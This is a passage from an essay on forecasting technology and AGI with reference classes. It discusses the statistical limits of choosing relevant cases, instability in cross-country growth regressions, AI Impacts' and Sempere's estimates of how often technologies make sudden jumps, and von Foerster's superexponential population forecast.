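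### When there are only a few classes

Theising's algorithm had 109,792 past observations to choose from when forecasting Amazon's sales from 2018. A technology forecaster may have only four or five classes, which is too few to estimate τ precisely. Suppose the average adoption lags of four classes have a standard deviation of 6 years. Even if those averages were exact and came from a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for τ would run from 3.4 to 22 years. In the earlier example, the forecast would be about 20 years if τ were 3.4 years and about 11 years if τ were 22.

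With 31 classes, the interval would shrink to between 4.8 and 8 years, and the forecasts to between 18 and 14. But Fink and his co-authors had only 31 technologies, so each would be in its own class, and they could not separate the differences between classes from the variation within them.

Estimating similarity is even harder, because every characteristic needs its own weight w. With a few dozen technologies, very different weights may fit the past equally well. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* describes how two models can pass all the same statistical tests and still make very different predictions.

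A forecaster can borrow a value of τ from a field with more data, but then has to argue that classes differ by about as much in both fields. Alternatively, the forecaster can fix the list of classes in advance and publish the forecast for a range of τ. In the example, anyone who thinks τ is between 3 and 12 years should expect adoption to take between 12 and 21 years, which rules out the original answers of 10 and 25 years as best estimates. This range still assumes that the new technology's class differs from the others about as much as they differ from one another. Yudkowsky would reject that assumption for AGI, and no estimate of τ from past technologies can test it.

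## Can the data show which cases are relevant?

The broad approach depends on the claim that, with enough data, statistical inference can determine which cases are relevant. Courts would like this to be true, because opposing sides in a lawsuit often propose different reference classes.

*The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) recounts a standard example, the drug-smuggling case *United States v. Shonubi*. In 1991, officers at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport caught Charles Shonubi with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had carried on all eight. The first estimate multiplied the last load by eight, but the judgment based on it was overturned for lack of "specific evidence". Analysts then used the loads of 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the airport during the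 period of his trips. They could also have used smugglers of every nationality, or Nigerian smugglers at every airport. Shonubi worked as a toll collector on a New York bridge, and a class of toll collectors would have given a very different total.

### Choosing a class as choosing a model

Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, argues that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. On this view, a class that is too narrow is an overfitted model, and one that is too broad is a model too simple to capture a real pattern. Statisticians have scores for this trade-off, and Cheng proposes using them to compare classes. One is the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC):

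AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and L is the probability the fitted model gives to the data. A lower score is better, so an extra detail is worth adding to the model only if it improves the fit enough to lower the score.

Suppose a forecaster has adoption lags for 31 technologies and is deciding whether to average digital and other technologies separately. If the errors are normally distributed, the split improves the AIC only if it reduces the sum of squared errors by more than 1 − e^(−2/31), or about 6%. With five technologies, the reduction would have to exceed about 33%.

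Reductions of this size can occur by chance. A meaningless label, such as whether a technology's name has an even number of letters, would pass about one time in six with 31 technologies and almost one time in three with five. A forecaster who tried ten unrelated meaningless labels on the 31 technologies would have about an 85% chance of finding at least one that passed. So the score is most useful when the forecaster has only a few candidates, each chosen for a reason.

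Cheng claims to have solved the problem only for courts. Nobody knows how to find the single best model, but a jury only has to decide which side's class is better. A technology forecaster also has to draw up the list of candidates, and can't select a feature that isn't on it.

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, responds to Cheng with the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't. Franklin proposes starting with as many features as the data allow, then using an algorithm to reduce or remove the weight on those that don't help predict the outcome. This makes the list of features longer, but the algorithm needs enough cases to distinguish useful features from those that match the outcome by chance.

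### Do neural networks escape the problem?

Buchholz thinks that neural networks sometimes avoid this trade-off. He starts from the traditional requirements that a reference class be narrow, contain enough reliable data, and be homogeneous, meaning that dividing it further wouldn't change the prediction. It is hard to meet all three with ordinary statistical methods when there are more features than cases.

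Large neural networks can do surprisingly well in that situation. As a network grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises as the network begins to overfit. The error is high when the network is just large enough to reproduce its training data exactly, but can fall again as the network grows further. One explanation is that the usual training method tends to find solutions with small internal weights, so irrelevant features have little influence. Buchholz argues that such a network has in effect found a narrow, homogeneous class. In image recognition, for example, it can start with every pixel and learn which ones matter.

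He limits the claim to some problems with a great deal of data. Training can settle on an inferior solution, and slight changes to an image can fool some networks. His argument also assumes that the training cases and the new ones come independently from the same distribution, which a forecaster can't assume about the steam engine and advanced AI.

In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert reject even the limited claim. They point out that equally accurate neural networks often make different predictions about the same person. The objection is strong because the predictions should agree if each network had found the right class for that person. So a network can be accurate on average without showing which cases are relevant to any one prediction.

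### One prediction or thousands

Roth and Tolbert distinguish two versions of the problem. The individual reference class problem concerns one prediction about one case. In their example, a rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts in the crowd paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he did not pay is 99% if he is classed as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian.

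These particular counts happen to show that Alfred paid. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one person must belong to both groups, and that can only be Alfred. Someone who knew only the three percentages couldn't have worked this out.

The reference class problem at scale arises when two models make predictions about many cases. Both are right on average for every class that anyone has checked, but they often disagree about individuals. A hospital might have two such models of which patients will need to return. Roth and Tolbert show that the hospital doesn't have to choose between them arbitrarily, because it can use the disagreement to improve them:

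1. Find the patients on whom the models differ by more than some tolerance, ε.
2. Separate those for whom the first model predicts the higher risk from those for whom the second does, and take the larger group.
3. Compare both models' average predictions for this group with the share of its patients who actually returned.
4. Correct a model that is wrong about the group, and repeat.

Suppose the first model predicts an average risk of 30% for the group and the second predicts 10%. Whatever the true figure, at least one of them is off by 10 percentage points or more. If 12% of the patients returned, the hospital lowers the first model's predictions for that group by 18 points. Each correction reduces the corrected model's average squared error by at least a fixed amount. The error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end, and by then the models agree on nearly all patients.

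The number of cases required grows quickly as the tolerance shrinks:

cases needed ≈ √E × ln(1/δ) / ε^3.5

E is the models' initial squared error and δ is the accepted chance that the procedure fails. If E is 0.1 and δ is 5%, about 34,000 cases are enough to make the models agree within 5 percentage points on 95% of patients. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it gives only a rough idea of what smaller datasets could achieve.

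| Cases with known outcomes | Disagreement that could remain |
|---|---|
| 31 | More than 37 percentage points, on up to 37% of cases |
| 148 | More than 24 points, on up to 24% of cases |
| 1,000 | More than 14 points, on up to 14% of cases |
| 34,000 | More than 5 points, on up to 5% of cases |

The first two rows match the number of technologies in Fink and his co-authors' adoption data and in the HATCH dataset. With so few cases, the guarantee is too weak to settle most arguments about technology. Even with 34,000 cases, it applies only to the set as a whole, so the models could still disagree completely about a particular member such as Alfred.

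### Why the world economy is like Alfred

Suppose two models fit every past technology equally well but give different predictions about AGI. Roth and Tolbert's procedure would collect the cases where the models' predictions differ and compare those predictions with the outcomes. AGI is the only such case here, and its outcome is unknown. More data on ships or telephones would help only if the models' predictions also differed for them.

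A forecast of gross world product has the same difficulty, because it also concerns a single case whose outcome is unknown. A forecaster can create more cases by splitting the question into smaller ones, such as how fast each country will grow or how quickly each industry will adopt a tool. The cases count as separate evidence only if they are reasonably independent, and Baumgärtner and Farmer's solar records from different countries mostly were not.

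Another option is to study the forecasting methods themselves. In a comment on a LessWrong post by taw, Robin Hanson proposed collecting many past topics of dispute and recording the features of each, including who now seems to have been right. A statistical analysis could then show which rules of thumb had worked, and the argument about AI could be compared with many whose results are known. Someone would still have to decide whether the AI dispute resembled the others, but the record would show how often such judgments had failed.

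### Why do some countries grow faster?

Economists have run a large practical test of whether statistics can find the relevant features, by trying to explain why some countries grow faster than others over several decades. There are about as many proposed explanations as countries, and theory rules out few of them. Sala-i-Martin (1997) observes in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions* that a good theorist could make almost any variable look important for growth.

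Most studies had used regressions, which estimate how growth varies with one factor while holding others constant. Each study included only a few factors, and a factor that mattered in one regression could stop mattering when researchers added another. In 1992, Ross Levine and David Renelt applied a strict test called extreme bounds analysis, running many regressions with different combinations of factors. A factor passed only if its estimated effect kept the same sign in all of them, even after adding or subtracting two standard errors.

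Sala-i-Martin repeated the test on 59 factors, using growth from 1960 to 1992. Every regression included income, life expectancy and primary school enrolment in 1960. He combined each factor with every trio of the remaining 58, which gave 30,856 regressions per factor. Only the Confucian share of the population passed. Even initial income failed when he tested it separately, although it was statistically significant in all but 7 of 32,509 regressions.

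He concluded that the test was too strict, since a single odd regression could rule out a factor. He instead gave more weight to regressions that fitted the data better and checked whether at least 95% of the resulting distribution of effects lay on one side of zero. By this standard, 21 of the 59 factors passed. The same data supported one factor or 21, depending on how the analyst defined a reliable result.

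Sala-i-Martin notes that the Confucian share of the population is zero in most countries and is mainly a label for East Asia's fast-growing economies. A forecaster can use it to identify countries that grew quickly between 1960 and 1992, but it gives little reason to expect fast growth anywhere else.

### Averaging over every model

Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller (2004), in *Determinants of Long-Term Growth*, removed the fixed variables and averaged over models of all sizes. They had 67 candidate factors for 88 countries, which makes 2^67 possible models, or about 150 billion billion. They ran a random sample of about 89 million and gave each model this weight:

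weight ∝ prior probability × n^(−k/2) × SSE^(−n/2)

Here n is the number of countries, k is the number of factors in the model, and SSE is the model's sum of squared errors. A factor's inclusion probability, the estimated chance that it belongs in the model, is the sum of the weights of all the models that contain it. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues assumed in advance that about seven factors mattered, so each factor started with a probability of 7/67, or about 10%. The data raised that probability for 18 factors. The strongest evidence was for the price of investment goods, primary schooling and initial income.

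Even in this study, the researchers had to choose which factors to include. They mostly kept those measured near the start of the period, because factors measured later might be results of growth rather than causes. This was sensible, but it excluded well-known measures of corruption and bureaucracy from 1985, so averaging could not show whether corruption mattered more than the factors they kept.

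### What happened when the data changed

The Penn World Table, a standard source for comparing countries' incomes, is regularly revised to correct errors and add newer price surveys. Ciccone and Jarociński (2010), in *Determinants of Economic Growth*, repeated the averaging on different versions of the table and found that many of the factors identified as important changed from one version to another.

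| Factor | Inclusion probability, version 6.0 | Inclusion probability, version 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of investment goods | 77% | 2% |
| Location in the tropics | 57% | 5% |
| Fertility | 3% | 91% |

Ten factors had a probability above 50% with at least one of versions 6.1 and 6.2. Eight of them were above 50% with only one version, and each of those moved by more than 40 percentage points between the two. Under the 2004 study's looser standard, 23 factors passed with at least one version, but 13 of them passed with only one. Malaria had passed with version 6.0 but failed with both later versions. The economist Jeffrey Sachs had used the version 6.0 finding to estimate the economic cost of the disease.

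The revisions did not have to be large to have this effect. With 88 countries, the formula raises the sum of squared errors to the power of −44. If a revision reduces the errors of every model containing one factor by 1.5%, their weight rises by:

0.985^(−44) ≈ 1.9

The factor becomes almost twice as likely relative to the others. In a simpler exercise with one factor per model, the best factor explained 33% of the variation in growth and had a probability of 84%, while the sixth-best explained 25% and had a probability of about 0.6%. The best factor was the number of years a country had been open to trade. In the next version of the data, its probability fell to 3%, while the probability for a label marking East Asian countries rose from 6% to 97%.

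Using a power of 44 assumes that the 88 countries are independent pieces of evidence. If neighbouring countries had so much in common that the 88 contained only as much information as 20, the power would be 10. The gap between explaining 33% and 25% would then make the first factor about three times as likely as the sixth, instead of about 140 times. Much of the apparent certainty may therefore come from counting the same evidence repeatedly.

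Feldkircher and Zeugner, in *The Impact of Data Revisions on the Robustness of Growth Determinants*, reply that much of the instability comes from how the averaging was set up. Each revision adds some countries and drops others, and they found that the results are more stable when researchers compare the same countries throughout. Ciccone and Jarociński also tried different prior assumptions, which didn't change their conclusion. The reply shows that researchers can reduce the problem, but also that their choice of set-up affects which factors appear relevant.

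*Is Newer Better?*, by Johnson, Larson and colleagues, found that growth studies covering longer periods were robust to revisions, while those using annual data were less so. Ciccone and Jarociński also used growth over decades, so their difficulty probably comes from choosing among 67 candidate factors with so few countries. A study that tests one well-motivated factor needs much less data.

### A few causes or many

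Researchers also have to assume how many factors matter. Giving every possible model the same prior probability implies that about 33 of 67 candidate factors matter, though it may look neutral. It also puts more than 99% of the prior probability on models with at least 25 factors. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues thought few researchers believed that so many factors matter. They assumed seven instead, because most growth studies use a moderate number.

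Under their formula, if every model starts out equally likely, adding a factor increases a model's weight only when it reduces the squared errors by more than about 5%. If the analyst expects seven factors, the reduction has to exceed about 9.5%. A factor that reduces the squared errors by 7% would therefore strengthen the model under the first assumption but weaken it under the second.

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, studied six problems in economics and finance, including growth across countries. Their method estimated from the data how many predictors to include and how far to shrink the effects of those it kept towards zero. It usually spread the probability over a wide range of models, many of which had a large number of predictors, rather than concentrating it on one small set of predictors. They called the belief that a few predictors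 are enough an "illusion of sparsity".

Fava and Lopes replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* that this result depended on the assumed distribution of the effects. When they changed that assumption, the method favoured a different number of predictors. Ciccone and Jarociński also cite later work on growth by Eduardo Ley and Mark Steel, whose preferred assumptions favoured models with only two to seven factors. With fewer than a hundred countries, it is hard to distinguish a few strong causes from many weak ones.

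### When relevance can stay uncertain

A forecast can be good even when the causes of the outcome are uncertain. Steel and Ley (1999), in *We Just Averaged over Two Trillion Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, also found that probability was spread over many models. Averaging the models predicted growth in countries left out of the analysis better than relying on one. If malaria and a tropical climate usually occur together, a revision that shifts weight from one to the other will barely change the forecast for most countries.

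The forecast will change for a tropical country that has eliminated malaria. New technologies often pose this problem. Suppose every technology in a dataset that spread quickly was digital and could run on existing networks. The data can't show which feature mattered. That doesn't affect the forecast for another technology with both features, but a digital technology that needs new power stations has only one of them, so the forecaster has to decide which feature made the earlier technologies spread quickly.

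Statistical inference is most likely to find relevant features when there are many more independent cases than candidate features and the new case combines features in familiar ways. Theising's forecasts of company sales came much closer to meeting these conditions than the growth studies, which had 88 countries for 67 factors. However, many of Theising's observations came from the same firms.

Forecasters with smaller datasets can check how much a result depends on their own assumptions. They can repeat the analysis with another version of the data and a different assumed number of causes. They can also add randomly generated features and count how many the method selects. If it selects them about as often as the real ones, it isn't identifying relevant features. Passing these checks would justify using a feature for cases like those in the dataset, but using it for AGI would still require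 an argument that it has the same effect there.

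## How often do technologies advance in sudden jumps?

There is no standard list of technologies comparable to the more or less agreed list of countries that economists use to study growth. Anyone who wants to know how often technologies advance in sudden jumps therefore has to make their own list, and the base rate they find depends heavily on how they make it.

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in 38 trends, such as the span of the longest bridge and the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing. It defined a discontinuity as a sudden advance worth at least ten years of progress at the previous rate.

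### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A trend has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years:

(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years

AI Impacts calls a jump "moderate" if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and "large" if it equals at least 100. The formula subtracts the years that actually passed, so a trend that stalls for a century and then catches up does not count as a jump.

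The answer depends on the shape of the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) assumes a straight line or a constant percentage rate of growth unless the data clearly follow some other curve. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship, the *Great Eastern*, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against exponential growth in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships, it was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the paper notes that those warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a particular date. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

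Whether a technology appears to jump depends just as much on how progress is measured. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took over a week. The cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for a 140-character message, but a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in cost-effectiveness.

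Many of the records were also short or erratic, so a researcher judged whether each jump was a clear break from the earlier trend. AI Impacts calls the clear breaks "robust".

### Why 32% is not a frequency

Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, Germany's long-range Paris Gun, the intercontinental missile and a new superconductor. Some events affected more than one trend, so together they produced 14 such discontinuities across 12 of the 38 trends.

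| What is counted | Share with a large, robust discontinuity |
|---|---|
| Trends | 32% |
| New data points in a trend | 1.4% |
| Years, averaged across trends | 0.1% |

All three rates come from the same data but measure different things, so someone can make jumps sound common or rare by choosing which rate to cite.

AI Impacts treats the 32% as a loose upper bound on how often technologies in general make such jumps, because its researchers deliberately searched for them. They collected about ninety suggestions from friends, readers and social media, offered a bounty for more, and searched for images of abrupt graphs. They then favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had easily found data. The bound is loose partly because the researchers studied some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

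The mixture of metrics affects the rate too. AI Impacts had 16 trends in what it calls product features, such as the size of a ship, which are desirable but aren't the main purpose of the product. Eleven of these (69%) had at least one large discontinuity, robust or not, compared with 4 of the other 22 trends (18%). Together that makes 39%. If product features had made up a tenth of the collection instead of two-fifths, the same rates would have given:

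0.1 × 69% + 0.9 × 18% ≈ 23%

Grace suggests that the Paris Gun reached its record altitude because Germany wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away and was willing to sacrifice accuracy and destructive power. Such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone wanted one. A collection full of such records will make jumps look common. Even so, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the study to support its claim that large jumps are rare in highly optimised fields.

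### A list of 50 technologies

Grace asked what a more random sample would show, and the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to find out in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of articles on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps when they compiled it. The list includes aviation, nuclear technology, candles, condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. Sempere read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its history contained a discontinuity. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18.

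He rated 12 of the discontinuities "big": aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, the automobile, the transistor and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR, a method of copying DNA).

12 / 50 = 24%

The transistor was only a "maybe". Without it, the figure is 11 / 50 = 22%.

If the 50 were a random sample, the standard error of the first figure would be √(0.24 × 0.76 / 50), or about 6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 37%, so dropping the transistor matters much less than the small sample size. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the cases overlap. For example, rockets and spaceflight are both on the list of big jumps and share much of their history.

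Sempere gave up precision to get a less biased sample. He could include technologies without usable numerical data, but he set no threshold in years for a "big" jump. He suspected that his own interest in discontinuities made him see too many.

An AI Impacts researcher replied that Sempere had estimated what share of technologies look like strong candidates for a jump, while AI Impacts had measured what share of strong candidates contain one. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.24 × 0.32, or about 8%. This matches Sempere's guess that a third of his 12 cases, or 4 in 50 technologies, would pass AI Impacts' test.

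AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies, which allows a small check on that guess. Sempere had rated seven of the eight big, and AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three of those seven, all large and robust. Three-sevenths of the 24% is about 10%. Seven cases are far too few to choose between 8% and 10%, but they suggest that many jumps that look big in an encyclopedia article don't show up in the data.

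Sempere also suspected that broad fields such as robotics would be more likely to contain a jump because they include more technologies, but found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow categories. Medium-sized jumps did appear more often in the broad categories, at 29% compared with 10%.

### Disputes about individual cases

Sempere included the transistor because of the MOSFET, the type that later became standard in integrated circuits. Rohin Shah, who had defended the use of base rates in the 2021 discussion of AGI, pointed out that the MOSFET was at first slower and less reliable than the transistors it replaced, and its advantages took decades to develop. Another reader noted that the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew at almost the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959.

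Printing is harder to classify. Shah accepted it as a jump, and Sempere thought it absurd that AI Impacts had not counted the fall in book prices after Gutenberg as a large and robust one. Grace explained that it was left out because prices had fallen by a similar amount not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. The number of books produced did jump, but hardly more than in nearby centuries. Its growth rate changed more clearly, with the doubling time falling from 104 years to 43, so whether printing belongs on the list depends on whether a lasting change in growth rate counts as a jump.

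Shah also questioned petroleum, radar and radio. He thought petroleum use might have soared only because it replaced other fuels, without suddenly making it easier for people to heat their homes or travel. He attributed radar's quick improvement to heavy government spending, and radio's to a rapid series of inventions. Other corrections could raise the count. Sempere rated cryptography a medium jump because of the one-time pad, a type of unbreakable code. A reader proposed public-key cryptography instead, which lets strangers communicate securely over a monitored channel. If that were a big jump, the original count would rise to 13, or 26%.

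| Cases counted as big jumps | Number | Share of 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere's original list | 12 | 24% | 14% to 37% |
| Without the transistor | 11 | 22% | 13% to 35% |
| Also without petroleum, radar and radio | 8 | 16% | 8% to 29% |
| Sempere's guess at how many are large and robust | 4 | 8% | 3% to 19% |

### From a whole history to a single step

Shah considered 24% a reasonable estimate of the chance that a technology makes a big jump at some point in its history. But he gave several reasons to use a much lower figure in the debate about AI. One was that the debate concerned a jump at a particular point, around when AI first reaches human ability. A technology can have many opportunities to jump, and the chance of a jump at any one may be small.

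A simple conversion divides a technology's history into n steps. It assumes that every technology has the same chance, p, of a big jump at every step, and that a jump at one step makes a jump at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through the whole history without a jump is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 76% gives:

p = 1 − 0.76^(1/n)

| Steps in the history | If 24% of technologies jump | If 22% do | If 8% do |
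|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

The transistor hardly affects the result, but changing the number of steps from 5 to 20 divides it by about four. Neither dataset determines how many steps there are. Shah started from a hypothetical 5%, which is consistent with a rate of 24% if a history has about five steps.

Sempere used years instead. Leaving out printing, he found that the 11 other technologies took an average of 88 years to make their first big jump, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. From this he estimated a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that jump at all. If 24% of technologies do, the chance of a big jump in a given decade is about 2.3%, close to the figure for ten steps. But the waits ranged from 13 to 163 years, so a constant annual chance is a crude approximation.

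Advances also seem to come in clusters. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) analysed 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks, from finding better superconductors to lapping Formula 1 circuits. New records tended to follow recent ones, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one tended to take. If large jumps follow the same pattern, the chance of one at a given step will be higher than the table suggests when a technology has just jumped, and lower when it has not advanced for years.

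Yin and Wang counted every improvement on the previous best, however small, so their result may not apply to large jumps. As a rough comparison, if AI Impacts' 88 discontinuities of all sizes had fallen at random among the 38 trends, about 34 trends would have had at least one, but only 20 did. The 14 large, robust discontinuities would have fallen in about 12 trends, and they did fall in 12.

This doesn't prove that large jumps are independent, because the robustness test removes some clusters. The Meidum Pyramid, built soon after the Pyramid of Djoser, was another large jump in height. Grace judged it not robust because, after Djoser, it was no longer clear what trend to expect. She also found that in 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one of those changes coincided with a discontinuity. A forecaster who has just seen a jump should therefore consider further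 fast progress more likely than the simple conversion implies.

### What more data could settle

A random sample of 500 technologies would reduce the margin of error on the 24% estimate from about 12 percentage points to about 4. Several people could rate each technology independently, as Sempere suggested, to reduce the effect of any one person's bias. Better records could settle factual questions, such as whether computing suddenly became cheaper after 1959.

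A much larger dataset covers one industry, electronic components. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records from two distributors to track 204 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They counted an advance whenever the best products, roughly the top 1%, raised the previous record by at least 26% from one year with usable data to the next. This happened in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or about 11%.

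The 11% can't replace AI Impacts' 0.1% a year, because the two projects define an advance differently. A 26% advance equals about ten years of progress for a product that has been improving by 2.3% a year, but only about nine months for integrated circuits, improving by 36.5% a year. The number of advances found also depends on the size of the threshold. In a smaller set of 29 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong found 63 episodes of rapid advance with a threshold of 26%, but only 18 when they required the record to rise by a factor of about two and a half.

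Their sample is also skewed toward change, because they required each capability to have changed by at least about 40%, which ruled out 185 of the 907 they considered. This made sense for studying how progress happens, but leaving out stagnant products raises the measured rate of advances.

M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether more data would help predict where the next advance would come. They started with a model that used only each capability's past progress, then added 20 measures of the products and manufacturers in the market. In 15 of the 19 years they tested, the extra measures made the model worse at ranking which capabilities would advance. The time since the last advance was also little help. The odds of another advance seemed to fall by about 9% with each year since the last one, but this could easily have been chance once they allowed for slow changes in the overall rate.

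However many records forecasters gather, they still have to decide which measure of progress matters. In 1903, the Wright brothers' aeroplane could already fly at about the speed of the fastest ocean liners, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aircraft improved for 16 years before one flew the Atlantic non-stop, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record crossing speed jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate, because aircraft could now fly far enough to make the crossing. An engineer who followed aircraft speed and range could have anticipated this jump, even though it would have looked sudden to a shipping company that watched only the crossing record.

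One reader of Sempere's post argued that forecasters should care most about the second perspective. The reader suggested that progress in large ships may look gradual to a historian but would not have looked gradual from Tokugawa Japan. Sempere and another reader disagreed about GPT-3, a language model with about ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) as the largest before it. Sempere thought it might be a discontinuity because OpenAI had built such a large model sooner than he expected. The other reader called it continuous because its performance had followed a known relationship with size. They agreed on the number of parameters but not on whether a sudden increase in scale should count as a technological jump.

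## Ten thousand years of economic growth treated as one process

A jump that looks enormous in a few centuries of data can look small in a longer record. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, plotted gross world product (GWP) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. On one of his graphs, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a straight line. If that line continued, GWP would become infinite in 2047.

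David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted one equation to the whole ten-thousand-year record of economic growth, so he never had to decide whether farming or industry was the better precedent for the coming century. This is the most ambitious form of the broad approach. An earlier version of the same equation produced a famous forecast that failed.

### An equation with an end date

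In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois used the equation to describe world population. In Roodman's notation it is:

y′ = s × y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the population, y′ is the amount it grows each year, and s and B are constants. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = s × y^B

If B is zero, the growth rate stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is positive, the population grows faster in percentage terms as it gets larger. This is superexponential growth, and it reaches infinity at a finite date. If B is 1, for example, every doubling of the population also doubles its growth rate. If the first doubling takes 40 years, the next takes 20, then 10, then 5, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into 80 years.

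The general solution is:

y = [s × B × (T − t)]^(−1/B)

Here t is the current date and T is the date when y becomes infinite. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, reports that the typical gap between the curve and the estimates was 7%. The best-fitting value of T was late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and von Foerster's team chose Friday 13 November 2026.

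The date was also von Foerster's birthday. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he did not really believe that the population would become infinite. But the data were real and the curve did fit them, and Pielke compared the curve with how the population actually grew.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | Above 5 billion since 1987 |
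| 2020 | 26.6 billion | Just under 8 billion |
| November 2026 | Infinite | About 8.3 billion |

The curve forecast population well for about three decades. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose retrospective is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), found that it consistently beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Demographers had called the forecast "manifestly absurd" when it appeared, and they were right about its prediction for 2026.

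SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says population began to fall behind the curve around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says it was still ahead in 1994. The difference is too small to matter and may only reflect different population estimates.

The growth rate would have given an earlier warning. Willms notes that the best-fitting B was about 1, so the curve requires a growth rate of one divided by the number of years left. In 1968 it required about 1.7% a year, and the actual rate was 2.1%, which Roodman gives as the all-time peak. By 1979 the curve also required 2.1%, and after that it required faster growth than the world had ever achieved. (Using the peak of 2.3% in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* moves this date to 1983.) Population stayed near the curve for about another decade because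 it had started out ahead.

The population growth rate peaked within a few years of the forecast. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." The demographer Dean Spears explains in the same article that population had boomed mainly because fewer people died young. Deaths can fall only so far, and parents tend to have fewer children once most children survive. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

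Von Foerster and his colleagues offered a kind of hindcast, calculating that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. But both calculations use a formula that the researchers chose in 1960, when they already knew that it fitted the centuries after Charlemagne and Napoleon as well as those before. In Birchenall's example, an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated the trends of the Neolithic period, when farming began, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

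### More people, more ideas

Superexponential growth requires people to affect one another, but ordinary exponential growth doesn't. If two separate populations each grow exponentially by 1% a year, so does their total. In the superexponential case with B at 1, dividing a population into two isolated halves would halve the growth rate of each. Von Foerster explained that humans can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming the limits that hold back other animals.

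In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer made this more precise by treating technology as the link. Many people can use an idea without using it up, so a discovery is more valuable in a larger population. The simplest form of his model has three parts:

1. Each person has some chance of producing a useful idea, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population.
2. Output depends on technology, labour and a fixed amount of land. More people farming the same land produce more in total but less each.
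3. Population grows whenever income is above subsistence, until income per person falls back to that level.

If A is technology and p is population, output per person is proportional to A × p^(α−1), where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how much extra labour adds to output. The third assumption keeps output per person constant, so population can grow only as technology improves:

population growth = technology growth / (1 − α)

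Technology growth is proportional to population, so population growth is also proportional to population. This is von Foerster's equation with B equal to 1, but now it follows from assumptions that one can check separately.

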